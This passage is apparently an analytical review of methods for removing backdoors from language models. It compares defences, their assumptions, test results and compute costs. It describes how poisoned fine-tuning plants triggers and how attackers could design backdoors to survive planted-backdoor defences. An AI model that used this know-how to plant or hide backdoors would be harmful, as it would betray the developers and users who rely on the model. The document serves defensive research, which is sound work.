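- Before fine-tuning, the developer adds several specialised modules to the model, along with a mechanism that divides the work among them.
- During fine-tuning, this mechanism directs the malicious behaviour into one designated module, while the others learn the ordinary task.
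- Before release, the developer sets a single control parameter to zero, which takes the designated module out of use.

The last step is simple because the modules' outputs are added together. If g is the control parameter and M(x) is the designated module's output, the layer computes

y = (output of everything else) + g·M(x),

and the last term disappears when g is 0. *Noise-Robustness Through Noise* (2025) used a similar design for training data with errors in it. One module absorbed the noise, and the finished model answered with the remaining modules only.

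The researchers tested the method on four model families, three kinds of attack and two kinds of task. According to Antipov, the attack success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 10% in most tests, and ordinary answers changed little.

This method can fail because the developer doesn't know which examples are poisoned and so may not divide them correctly between modules. If poisoned examples train one of the other modules, the released model keeps the backdoor. If too many ordinary examples train the designated module, the model loses what it learned from them when the developer switches that module off. A developer who publishes the weights should also delete the module, since anyone could otherwise set the parameter back to 1.

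This design suits a developer who wants to treat every model. The protection is part of the training run, so nobody has to search for triggers, decide which models look suspicious or schedule a separate repair. The final step is the same for clean and backdoored models. BEEAR, by contrast, requires someone to list the unwanted behaviours for each kind of model, and deleting directions from an adapter requires someone to decide how many to delete.

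However, the method only works on backdoors learned during that fine-tuning run. It can't remove one that was already in the base model, because the base weights stay in use when the designated module is off. Cleaning the adapter fails on such backdoors for the same reason, so a company that builds on someone else's base model would also need something like CROW or BEEAR. Later clean training may not remove these backdoors either. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted some by adding poisoned documents to the pretraining data, and they survived three later stages of clean training, the last of which rewarded the model for answers that a program could check.

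The method also can't help a company that receives a finished model, since the training is already over. It can't stop an attacker who edits the weights directly, either. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues) did this with fewer than ten dormant neurons. Fine-Pruning might do better against that attack.

### Which backdoors break which method

All of these methods assume that a backdoor is more compact, more abrupt or otherwise more unusual than the rest of what a model has learned. This is plausible for a phrase that produces a fixed reply, which is a strange thing for a model to learn. It is less plausible for the coding model if it is triggered by working for a certain firm and the target behaviour is a mistake programmers make anyway. The last column of the table is partly inference, since the original papers include few tests on backdoors designed to defeat their methods.

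| Method | Assumption | What the defender needs | A backdoor that breaks the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | The backdoor fades as the model learns from clean data | Weights, clean data | One that clean examples never activate |
| Fine-Pruning | The backdoor sits in neurons that are quiet on normal inputs | Weights, clean data | One that shares busy neurons with ordinary skills |
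| BEEAR | The trigger shifts activations in a uniform way towards behaviour the defender can describe | Weights, examples of good and unwanted answers | One whose target behaviour nobody thought to list |
| CROW | The trigger causes abrupt changes between layers | Weights, about 100 clean examples | One that an attacker has trained to change the activations gradually |
| Adapter cleaning | The backdoor uses a few directions that the adapter's useful skills don't need | Adapter weights, trusted base model | One spread over all the adapter's channels, or one in the base model |
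| Isolated module | Malicious learning ends up in the designated module | Control of the fine-tuning run | One in the base model, or one that someone adds afterwards |

An adapter has little room to store a backdoor separately from useful learning. Fu and Gao measured the overlap between the main direction of the trigger's effect and the main direction of the adapter's ordinary work. On a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical), the overlap averaged 0.55. When they applied NEEDLE, which protects useful directions, to this adapter, the attack success rate (ASR) was still 27.5%, even though they had given NEEDLE the trigger.

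Most of the methods also have a setting that controls how much they change the model, such as the number of channels to delete, the weight α or the angle threshold. If the change is too small, the backdoor survives, and if it is too large, the model loses useful skills. Developers can measure the loss of skills with ordinary tests, but they need a trigger to check whether the backdoor survived, and the only triggers they are sure to know are ones they planted themselves.

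## Can planting known backdoors help remove unknown ones?

Planting a known backdoor in a model and then removing it often weakens an unknown backdoor too, if the two trigger similar behaviour. In several tests on models with up to 13 billion weights, the unknown backdoor's attack success rate fell from above 80% to below 10%. When the two backdoors triggered different behaviour, the unknown one often survived. Researchers have barely tested the approach against attackers who design a backdoor to survive it.

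### Two ways to use a planted backdoor

The developer of the coding model doesn't know the phrase "for the Halden migration", but it can make up another, such as "silver teapot", and train the model to leave out the security check whenever a request contains it. The developer then trains the model to include the check even when a request contains "silver teapot". If both phrases act on the model in much the same way, the second round of training should also weaken the effect of the Halden phrase.

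The developer can also plant backdoors in copies of the model, see which weights change each time, and reset those weights in the original, as Li and Kim do. This avoids one risk of the teapot procedure, that a failed clean-up leaves the model with an extra backdoor.

### Where the backdoor was in Llama 2

Each layer of a language model has an attention module, followed by an MLP, which processes each token separately. Li and Kim fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on poisoned data, recorded how the weights changed, and then undid parts of the change to see what the backdoor needed:

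- When they undid all the changes to attention, the backdoor still worked.
- When they undid all the changes to the MLPs, it disappeared.
- When they undid the MLP changes in a run of neighbouring layers, it survived until the run reached 12 of the 32 layers. If they also undid the attention changes in those layers, four to six layers were enough.
- When they shuffled the MLP changes among the layers, it still worked.

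Li and Kim conclude that the MLPs store the link between trigger and target behaviour in many redundant copies, and that attention only amplifies the trigger's signal. This would explain why deleting a few suspicious neurons so often fails. But they also write that the backdoor stayed active as long as a few changed MLPs remained, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that it disappeared when 20 of them were left.

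### Li and Kim's method

If many parts of the model store the link, a defender needs a way to find them all without the trigger. Li and Kim look for MLP channels that change whenever the model learns a new backdoor. A channel is one of the MLP's internal units, together with the weights that lead into and out of it. The procedure is as follows:

- Make six pairs of copies of the suspect model. For each pair, choose a new trigger, a new target behaviour and 500 ordinary instructions with answers.
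- Fine-tune one copy in each pair on the ordinary examples plus poisoned versions of them, and the other on the ordinary examples alone.
- Subtract the second copy's weights from the first's. The difference for pair i is Δᵢ.
- Score every channel, and reset the ones with the highest scores in the suspect model.
- Fine-tune the result for five passes over about 200 clean examples, to repair any damage to its ordinary abilities.

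The subtraction makes a clean reference model unnecessary. Both copies in a pair start from the suspect model and are trained on the same ordinary examples, so subtracting should mostly cancel out ordinary learning and any existing backdoor, leaving the effect of learning the new backdoor.

The score of channel j is

s_j = average of ‖Δᵢ,ⱼ‖ + λ · average of max(0, cos(Δᵢ,ⱼ, Δₗ,ⱼ)).

The first average covers the six pairs and measures how much the channel changed. The second covers every combination of two different pairs, i and l, and measures how consistently the channel changed in the same direction. Li and Kim set λ to 0.01.

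Size seems to matter much more than consistency. In a test on one refusal backdoor, ranking channels by size alone left an ASR of 10.26%, while ranking them by consistency alone left 77.04%. The combined score left 10.66%, with slightly better utility than size alone. Using several planted backdoors also helped. One pair of copies left an ASR of 40.91%, and adding more than five pairs brought little further gain.

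When they had access to all the weights, Li and Kim gave new random values to 3% of the MLP channels in the 7-billion-weight model and 8% in the 13-billion-weight one. When they could change only an adapter, they set 35% of its MLP changes to zero for the smaller model and 40% for the larger one. The table shows the ASR averaged over five attacks. For comparison, it includes CROW, which trains the model to change its activations more smoothly, and Fine-Pruning, which deletes neurons with low activations and then fine-tunes. Both of these methods had access to all the weights.

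| Model | Target behaviour | No repair | Fine-Pruning | CROW | Li and Kim, full weights | Li and Kim, adapter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Slanted tone | 28.2% | 10.9% | 8.7% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| | Refusal | 82.0% | 45.6% | 51.4% | 6.7% | 10.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | Slanted tone | 52.4% | 17.9% | 24.5% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| | Refusal | 87.7% | 61.8% | 68.4% | 26.5% | 12.9% |

(The published average for untreated refusal backdoors in the 13B model is 84.75%, but the five figures behind it average 87.7%.)

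The method did best in every row, but it partly failed in the last one. With full weights, each of the five refusal backdoors in the larger model still had an ASR between 19% and 32%. That reduction would hardly hinder an attacker who can send the trigger more than once. The adapter-only version did better on the same task, perhaps because the adapter held everything the model learned from the poisoned training, and the method deleted 40% of the adapter's changes to the MLPs.

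CROW does far worse here than in its inventors' own tests, where it left an average ASR of 7% for refusal backdoors in Llama-2-13B. Li and Kim attribute much of the gap to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. CROW's inventors used 0.001, at least five times the usual rate for adapters. Li and Kim found that CROW worked much worse at ordinary rates, and that plain fine-tuning on the same data at 0.001 also cut the ASR significantly. This casts doubt on the inventors' explanation of why CROW works. But a developer can use a high learning rate if the model keeps its utility, so the table probably understates what CROW can do.

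Li and Kim's method also needed adjusting for other models. On two code-writing models with a backdoor that printed "pwned", it cut the ASR from 67% to 2% and from 76% to 3%. On Mistral-7B, resetting MLP channels alone left the ASR high, so Li and Kim also had to reset some attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention module. Attention evidently matters more in Mistral-7B than in Llama 2. In one adapter test, resetting two heads as well as the MLP channels left the ASR at 53%, and resetting eight left it at 8%. Li and Kim could tell that two heads were too few because they had the trigger.

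### What the treatment did to ordinary abilities

Li and Kim report utility on three benchmarks for one backdoor, a BadNets-style attack on the model's tone. GSM8K contains school-level maths word problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions, and MT-Bench scores conversation out of ten.

| Model | Test | Never attacked | Backdoored | Treated, full weights | Treated, adapter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
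| Llama-2-7B | GSM8K | 22.97 | 13.57 | 17.63 | 20.92 |
| | MMLU | 46.35 | 46.67 | 43.96 | 46.81 |
| | MT-Bench | 6.27 | 3.52 | 5.68 | 5.56 |
| Llama-2-13B | GSM8K | 35.63 | 33.43 | 33.66 | 34.42 |
| | MMLU | 53.15 | 52.57 | 52.83 | 53.10 |
| | MT-Bench | 6.65 | 3.86 | 5.90 | 6.02 |

The treated models mostly perform better than the backdoored ones, because the attack had done damage, but they perform worse than the models that were never attacked. With full weights, the smaller model solved 17.63% of the maths problems instead of 22.97%, almost a quarter fewer, and both models lost more than half a point on MT-Bench.

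The maths score is noisy, however. When Li and Kim varied the share of reset channels from 1% to 6%, the score ranged from 9.17 to 19.62 with no steady trend. The table also leaves out the refusal backdoors, which were the hardest to remove.

### Planting a dummy backdoor and removing it

The teapot procedure changes the suspect model directly. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tested a version of it on backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. They began by checking whether different triggers act on the model in similar ways. For a trigger k, they measured the average change in a layer's activations,

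c(k) = average of [h(x ⊕ k) − h(x)],

where h(x) stands for the activations on prompt x. They then took the cosine between the changes for two triggers. In the middle and later layers, it was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two styles of writing. For triggers of different types, such as a word and a style, it was still often 0.6 to 0.8.

Part of this similarity may simply come from similar outputs. If two triggers both make the model start a reply with "Sure", the model's last layers have to do much the same thing in both cases. This may not matter for removal, as long as training against one trigger also changes what the other does.

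The defenders fine-tuned the suspect model on 200 harmful requests containing the dummy trigger "BadMagic", each followed by a harmful answer. They also included harmful requests without the trigger, each followed by a refusal, so that the model would not become harmful in general. Then they fine-tuned it on 200 requests containing the dummy trigger, each followed by a refusal.

| Unknown trigger in Llama-3.1-8B | No repair | Fine-tuning on refusals | CROW | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
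|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 75.8% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 90.9% | 58.6% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 76.8% | 16.2% | 2.0% |

The column for fine-tuning on refusals is a control. Those examples contained no trigger, and most of the backdoors survived, so the dummy trigger contributes something that ordinary safety training does not. With the dummy trigger, the unknown backdoors in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B had success rates of at most 3%. The dummy backdoor also ended at 3% or less in all three models. Utility held up in Llama but fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of ten in Mistral.

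Iwahana and colleagues assume that the defender knows what the attacker wants the model to do, but not what triggers it. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot with safety training, since compliance with harmful requests is an obvious target. The coding model's target behaviour would be much harder to guess, and BEEAR has the same problem.

### Making planted and unknown triggers produce the same reply

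Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, try to avoid that guess. They plant two triggers by training the model to answer both with the same harmless reply, "What can I say". In their main example, the attacker's trigger is "Current year 2024", which makes the model put "Aha" in front of its verdict on a film review. Once the two triggers were planted, the attacker's trigger also produced "What can I say", although nobody had trained the model to give that reply to it. The defenders then trained the model to answer normally to prompts containing the planted triggers, and it went back to answering normally to the attacker's trigger too.

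An extra penalty during planting pulls the two known triggers together in the last layer. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average activations for the two triggers, the penalty adds up how far each triggered input lies from its own average and from the other one:

avg₁‖h − μ₁‖² + avg₂‖h − μ₂‖² + avg₁‖h − μ₂‖² + avg₂‖h − μ₁‖².

Here avg₁ and avg₂ are averages over inputs with the first and second trigger. The aim is to create one large region of activations that leads to the planted reply, so that the activations produced by the unknown trigger also fall inside it.

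Lin and colleagues tested the method on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using three triggers: the word "cf", the year phrase and a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method cut the average attack success rate from at least 94% in each model to 5.9% in Mistral, 2.9% in Llama 3 and 4.4% in Qwen. Fine-tuning on clean data left the rate between 41% and 90%. When the attacker had planted the backdoor by direct editing or by corrupting human feedback, the method cut the rate to at most 8.25%. Average MMLU scores hardly changed.

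They also tested which attention heads the backdoor used by disabling one head at a time, forcing it to spread its attention evenly over earlier tokens. Before the planting, disabling a head in the most important layer cut the ASR of the attacker's trigger by about 40% on average. After the planting, the cut was about 94%, and the most important layer had moved from layer 18 to layer 4, where the planted triggers also had their effect. This is good evidence that the planted and original backdoors came to share a pathway.

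Lin and colleagues' result doesn't necessarily contradict Li and Kim's finding that attention doesn't store the backdoor, because the experiments differ. Li and Kim undid only the changes that poisoning had made to the attention modules, while Lin and colleagues disabled whole attention heads, including their normal ability to carry information from one word to the next. A backdoor could depend on that ability even if poisoning hadn't changed it.

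The result is encouraging because "Aha" and "What can I say" are different replies. But the defenders had clean examples from the same task the attacker had poisoned, such as film reviews, and a developer with an unknown model wouldn't know which task to use. The method also did worse when the trigger was a sentence structure, leaving an ASR of 23% in Llama 3.

### When removing one backdoor removes another

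Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied the central assumption more directly. They planted up to eight backdoors in the same model, then removed one at a time and measured the effect on the rest. The backdoors came in four pairs: switching to French or German, describing something positive or negative, writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", and writing in capitals or lower case. Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu".

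To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model on about 20,000 ordinary texts. They inserted the trigger into 1% of the texts (about 200) and left the rest of each text unchanged, so that the model would learn to ignore the trigger. Training on the same kind of texts without triggers had no effect on the backdoors, so the models weren't forgetting them just because of the extra training.

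In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either capitalisation backdoor also suppressed the French one, but removing the Bob backdoor left it almost intact. The Bob and Alice backdoors were the hardest to suppress in all six models. In Llama-3.1-8B, their average ASR stayed near 100% when the team removed backdoors from the other pairs. This is a concern for the approach because these backdoors produce a fixed reply, which is the simplest target behaviour and the one scanners find most easily.

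Bouger and colleagues also asked what separates the successes from the failures. For inputs containing a given trigger, they measured how far each attention head's and each MLP's activations moved when they removed that trigger's backdoor. They did the same for the removal of every other backdoor, and compared the two lists of distances:

distance between removals = Σ |d(other removal) − d(direct removal)|,

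with the sum running over all heads and MLPs. When another removal came close to the direct one, the backdoor usually disappeared, and it did so suddenly once the distance fell below some threshold. The rank correlation between this distance and the remaining ASR was about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the two Gaperon models.

The measure is more useful for explaining past results than for defending a model. Computing it requires the unknown trigger and a copy of the model with that backdoor already removed, and a developer who had both would not need the method.

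The makers of the Gaperon models planted the French and German backdoors during the original training. Removing either one removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which Bouger and colleagues had added much later, also weakened both. So removing a backdoor planted later can weaken one that has been in the model since its original training. Here too, though, the triggers were short sequences of words.

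### Planting harmless data instead of a backdoor

In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) report that the planted material doesn't have to be a backdoor. They train the suspect model on science questions, then make it unlearn them while continuing to train it on general trivia. The unlearning step minimises 1 − cos(h, −h₀), where h is the model's last-layer activations on the science questions and h₀ is their starting direction. This loss starts at 2 and reaches 0 when the activations point in the opposite direction.

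The reported attack success rate (ASR) fell from more than 93% to below 1% in three models. A hidden ownership mark also survived in each model. A harsher way of unlearning the questions removed the backdoors almost as well but destroyed the mark.

These results would be important if they held up, because science questions have nothing in common with the attacker's target behaviour. But the paper includes no comparison with a model trained on the trivia alone, so it is unclear what the science questions contribute. The paper also gives inconsistent sizes for two of the models, with about 1 billion weights each in the text but 7 and 8 billion in the results table.

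More seriously, three of Rachapudi and colleagues' baseline rows match Lin and colleagues' averages for three different models to two decimal places, in both attack success rate (ASR) and accuracy. The rows are labelled as results for typos, repeated words and phrases, and Rachapudi and colleagues don't explain the match. Their result deserves little weight until someone else repeats the experiment.

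The method also detects backdoors before removing them, since it repairs only models that fail a test. The test compares how easily the suspect model and a clean one learn a new backdoor. The team found that a model with existing backdoors starts with a lower error on the new backdoor. A developer who already has a suitable clean model may not need the suspect one.

### Does the unknown backdoor have to resemble the planted one?

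Planting a known backdoor usually still helps remove an unknown one when their triggers differ. Li and Kim took the channels they had found for one tone backdoor and reset them in models with four other kinds of trigger for the same target behaviour. The remaining attack success rate was 0% to 5%. Iwahana and colleagues' dummy trigger word also worked against backdoors triggered by a style of writing.

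There are exceptions, such as the sentence structure that kept 23% in Lin and colleagues' test. When Bouger and colleagues replaced the positive backdoor's three-word trigger with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the positive one. This is weak evidence, because they chose a pair that had already shown only limited transfer. But they acknowledge that their models may partly have learned to ignore sequences of three odd words, which wouldn't help against other triggers.

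The problem is bigger when the planted backdoor produces a different behaviour from the unknown one. When Li and Kim used the channels from the tone backdoor on a refusal backdoor, the attack success rate fell only from 98.84% to 84.26%. Channels found with planted refusal backdoors brought it down to 7.54%. The tone channels may have more to do with insults than with backdoors in general, because the planted triggers in the examples on Li and Kim's project page all produce insults. Iwahana and colleagues similarly found that a dummy backdoor that produced an insult did not reliably remove one that produced harmful answers.

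This weakens the claim that such methods need no prior knowledge, because several of them need a good guess about the target behaviour, even though they don't need the trigger. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummy backdoors with different target behaviours and removing them together. That might work, though it would take more compute and reduce the model's utility somewhat, and the developer would still have to think of the right behaviours. In the coding model, removing a dummy backdoor that prints "pwned" might not remove one that leaves out an input check.

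### Attackers who know about the method

An attacker can read these papers too, and can choose a backdoor because it differs from the ones a defender is likely to plant.

| Paper | Main models, with release years | Test against an attacker who adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Kim | Llama 2, Code Llama and Mistral, 7–13 billion weights (2023) | None |
| Iwahana and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, mostly 7–8 billion (2023–2024) | None |
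| Lin and colleagues | Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, 7–8 billion (2024) | Harmful answer delayed until after a refusal |
| Bouger and colleagues | Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon, 1–8 billion (2024–2025) | None |
| Rachapudi and colleagues | Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, sizes unclear (2023–2024) | None |

Lin and colleagues tested their method against what they call an adaptive attack, in which the backdoored model first writes that it can't help and then gives the harmful answer anyway. This is a mild test, because the attack changes the timing of the harmful text but isn't designed to keep the backdoor's activations away from those of the planted triggers. The method reduced the attack success rate to 0% in both models they tried, but with only 26 test prompts, the true rate could still be as high as 11%. Some of the older defences also reached 0% in one of the two models.

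Iwahana and colleagues argue that attackers would find it difficult to adapt, because the defender adds the dummy backdoor only after the attacker has handed over the model. But the attacker probably doesn't need to know which dummy trigger the defender will use. The attacker can run the published method on their own copy with several dummy triggers and adjust the backdoor until it survives them all. Both Iwahana and colleagues and Bouger and colleagues also mention a more direct attack, in which the backdoor is trained to affect the activations differently from ordinary backdoors.

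Planting known backdoors may work better for some target behaviours than others. A backdoor that makes a chatbot answer harmful requests has to overcome the model's tendency to refuse, so it may be hard to build one that has nothing in common with a planted backdoor that does the same. An attacker who wants subtly insecure code has more freedom to build something different. A backdoor that checks a digital signature, like those in the undetectability proofs, would probably have even less in common with a planted backdoor triggered by a phrase.

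The age and size of the models are another limitation. Nearly all of the main results come from models with 8 billion weights or fewer, and Llama 2 was more than two years old when Li and Kim published their paper. When Kim, Lampos and Drayson tested Li and Kim's method on two models from 2025, it did less well, leaving an average ASR of about a third. Those models are smaller than Llama 2, so size alone can't explain the weaker results, but the backdoors also differed.

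## What does removal cost in quality, compute and time?

Compute is probably the smallest of the three concerns. By a rough estimate, even a method with thirteen rounds of fine-tuning uses less than a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute. Quality losses are harder to predict. They have ranged from almost nothing to a complete loss of accuracy on clean image classifiers, and researchers have made few such measurements on language models. The added time depends mostly on whether a developer treats the model before or after evaluating it.

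### Removal on models that were already clean

Li and colleagues raised the objection that repair can harm clean models and waste computation on them. They tested five removal procedures on a clean image classifier and on one of the same design with a BadNets-style backdoor, so the losses can be compared.

| Procedure | What it does | Points lost, clean classifier | Points lost, backdoored classifier |
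|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | Deletes neurons | 18.8 | 4.8 |
| I-BAU | Trains against a worst-case change to the pictures | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| ARGD | Trains the model to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| NAD | An earlier version of the same idea | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| MCR | Combines the model with a fine-tuned copy | 0.4 | 3.7 |

ANP lowered the clean classifier's accuracy about four times as much as the backdoored one's, while MCR lowered it about a tenth as much. With only one classifier of each kind, some of this difference may be chance, but it suggests that developers can't assume a procedure will lower accuracy equally in clean and backdoored models. ANP may have done more damage to the clean classifier because pruning deletes whatever looks most suspicious, and in a clean model all of that may be useful.

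The loss in quality also depends on how much trustworthy data is available. When Li and colleagues gave the removal methods only 100 clean images instead of 1,000, ARGD cut the backdoored classifier's accuracy from 91.2% to 49.5%, and ANP cut it to 64.6%. NAD kept accuracy at 87.3%, but the backdoor still worked 88.8% of the time. A large developer has far more clean data than this, so it would probably lose less accuracy.

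Li and colleagues' own repair method runs only after a detector has flagged the model, so they record no loss for it on clean models. In practice there would be some false alarms, but they wouldn't change the result much. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of clean models and each of those loses 3.4 points when repaired. The average loss over all clean models is then 0.07 points, compared with 3.4 if the developer repairs every model. The objection is therefore strong for clean models, but it leaves out the harm from backdoored models that the detector misses.

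### Most papers don't report this cost

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. Most of the papers don't discuss what the defence does to a clean model, although more have in recent years. Only about 5% report how long the defence takes to run.

The team then tested a set of defences itself, including on models trained without poisoned data. Three of the defences repair an image classifier after it has been trained. The table shows average accuracy with each one on two image datasets, CIFAR-100 (100 labels) and ImageNet (1,000 labels). The first row averages the published figures for four types of untreated network.

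| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model, untreated | 79.9% | 69.4% |
| After NAD | 68.3% | 0.1% |
| After I-BAU | 39.6% | 1.2% |
| After AIBD | 3.6% | No result |

NAD reduced the ImageNet classifiers to the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.1% with 1,000 labels. The same method lowered the accuracy of Li and colleagues' clean classifier, which had ten labels, by only 0.6 points. With 100 labels, the loss was about 12 points.

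These figures probably understate what several of the methods can do, as Abad and colleagues acknowledge, because they used the default settings from each method's published code. Some runs also failed, so the averages don't always cover the same networks. A developer whose classifier dropped to 0.1% would notice immediately and try gentler settings. A loss of two or three points is a harder case, because the developer might accept it for the sake of safety without knowing whether the model ever had a backdoor.

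ABL is a defence that tries to unlearn examples that look poisoned during training. It had almost no effect on accuracy when the training data was clean, with 79.9% on CIFAR-100 and 69.7% on ImageNet. When 0.5% of the ImageNet training data was poisoned, accuracy dropped to 0.2%. A developer would have to test a method like this on both clean and poisoned data before using it on every training run.

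The largest comparison of repair methods, *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024), doesn't settle the question. It tested 16 methods against eight attacks. Combining those attacks with three sets of pictures, four types of network and three levels of poisoning gave 288 attack scenarios. In each scenario the defender had 2, 10 or 100 clean pictures per label, and the team repeated each test with ten random selections of pictures, for a total of 122,236 experiments.

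They measured the loss of accuracy relative to what the model had before:

accuracy reduction ratio = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before.

A four-point drop therefore counts as 5% for a model that started at 80% and 10% for one that started at 40%. Dunnett and colleagues found that results varied considerably between settings, and that most of the newer methods weren't substantially better or more consistent than two early ones. Papers that introduce a method often claim that it beats all earlier ones, and this finding is a reason to distrust that claim. All 288 scenarios begin with a backdoored model, so the benchmark doesn't measure how repair affects a clean one.

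There is even less evidence for language models. *Plato's Form* and the OrthoPurify paper are exceptions, and both report little or no quality loss on clean models in most of their tests. Most other papers compare a treated model with the backdoored model it came from. That comparison understates the quality loss if the attack had already damaged the model, as it had in some of Li and Kim's tests.

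### Damage that benchmarks can miss

Over 9,000 models on the website Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone has altered them so that they no longer refuse requests. Harabor and colleagues point out that individuals upload most of these models, that some have had millions of downloads, and that their weights always differ from those of the original model. A user who compares an abliterated model with the original will therefore find differences whether or not it has a backdoor. A treatment that removed backdoors from every such model using little compute would be very useful.

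The team tried steering, which leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv.

One way to try to switch off a backdoor is to push a layer's activations, h, in a fixed direction, v, with strength α. In tests on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights, no single push switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the model. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who has just downloaded a model doesn't know the trigger.

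They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. The difference in length explains why. Suppose steering spoils one token in 200, at random. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so the score would hardly change. A written answer of 300 tokens would have a 78% chance of containing at least one spoiled token, and one may be enough to make a computer program fail.

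Steering differs from changing the weights, so other removal methods may do less of this kind of damage. But many papers on those methods also rely on multiple-choice tests to show that the model still works. Li and Kim also used tests with written answers, and their smaller model's score fell much more on the maths problems than on the multiple-choice questions. A sensible test for the coding model would be to have it write several hundred programs before and after treatment and run them all.

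Small losses in quality take a lot of testing to find. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, a developer may want to know whether treatment has lowered that by one percentage point. If the treated and untreated versions answer separate sets of questions, each set needs about 12,000 questions to distinguish a one-point drop from chance at the usual 95% level. Giving both versions the same questions takes far fewer, about 1,900 if one version is right and the other wrong on 5% of them.

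Tests of a treated model should cover its refusal of harmful requests as well as its ordinary skills. The work on NEEDLE showed that the directions a backdoor uses can overlap with those a model uses to refuse such requests, so treatment could make a model easier to misuse without lowering any of its benchmark scores.

### How much compute removal takes

A common estimate for the compute needed to train a language model is

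C = 6 × N × T,

where N is the number of weights, T is the number of tokens in the training data, counting repeats, and C is the number of arithmetic operations. About a third of this is the forward pass, and the rest goes into working out how to change the weights. A scanner that uses only forward passes therefore needs about 2 × N × T.

Li and Kim's method is a good one to cost because it needs more training than most, with six pairs of fine-tuned copies and a final repair. The method fixes some of the quantities:

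- Each pair uses 500 ordinary examples.
- The final repair makes five passes over about 200 examples.

The other quantities here are assumptions:

- The poisoned copy in each pair also trains on 500 poisoned examples, so a pair processes 1,500 examples per pass.
- The twelve copies train for five passes, like the final repair.
- An example is 300 tokens long, including the answer.

The twelve copies then process 45,000 examples and the repair another 1,000. At 300 tokens each, that is 13.8 million tokens.

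Microsoft's scanning procedure generates 510 texts and finally tests ten candidate triggers on 24 questions each. If each text is 300 tokens long, the scanner scores 1,000 candidates on 20 questions each, and each question takes 100 tokens in both scoring and final testing, the scan would use about 2.2 million tokens.

Meta pretrained the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens. Leading developers often don't publish these numbers, so I assume that a very large model has a trillion weights and is pretrained on 20 trillion tokens. I also assume that a graphics card performs 400 trillion useful operations per second.

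| | 7 billion weights | 1 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ operations | 4.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Removal by Li and Kim's method | 5.8 × 10¹⁷ | 8.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Pretraining | 8.4 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Removal as a share of pretraining | 1 part in 145,000 | 1 part in 1.4 million |
| Removal, in time on one card | 24 minutes | 58 hours |

The share in the fourth row depends only on the numbers of tokens, because the number of weights cancels out. It would be the same for a model that uses only some of its weights for each token, as many large models do. Even if the trillion-weight model needed 1,000 times as much data as the smaller one, removal would still take less than 0.1% of the compute used in pretraining.

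Other methods, such as CROW and NEEDLE, need even less. Trying several settings of Li and Kim's method takes little extra compute, because the developer can keep the results of the twelve fine-tuning runs and repeat only the reset and the final repair, which uses 1,000 of the 46,000 examples.

Memory is a bigger obstacle for small organisations. Fine-tuning all the weights takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per weight, which covers the weight itself and the records that training keeps about it. That is 112 gigabytes for the smaller model and 16 terabytes for the larger one, enough to fill 200 cards with 80 gigabytes each. A company could train an adapter instead, but it would still have to hold the original weights in memory, which takes about 2 terabytes for the larger model.

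Compute matters more to a website that hosts other people's models. In the earlier example, a site has 100,000 models and a detector flags 2,088 of them. If each model has 7 billion weights, scanning them all and repairing the flagged ones would take about 3,000 hours on one card, while repairing them all without a scan would take about 40,000 hours. At $2 per hour, the first option costs $6,000 and the second $80,000. The second is 13 times as expensive, but it comes to 80 cents per model. Li and colleagues are right that most of the $80,000 would be wasted on clean models, but the sum seems too small to decide whether to scan first. Checking 100,000 repaired models for damage would probably cost the site much more than repairing them.

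Operation counts also understate the computing needed in practice. Abad and colleagues' 2,798 successful experiments took more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each, on image classifiers far smaller than a 7-billion-weight model. That total includes defences that train the classifier from scratch. Three of the defences did not finish within ten hours, and some runs failed after using more than 300 gigabytes of memory. Some defences were slower on clean models than on backdoored ones, probably because they kept searching when there was nothing to find. A developer who treats every model would almost always be treating a clean one.

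### How much time removal adds before release

Changing a model's weights makes earlier test results out of date, so the developer has to measure the model's abilities again and repeat the safety evaluations. These check, for example, whether the model refuses dangerous requests and how much it could help someone planning a cyberattack. Some evaluations take specialists days, so they can delay a release much longer than the repair itself.

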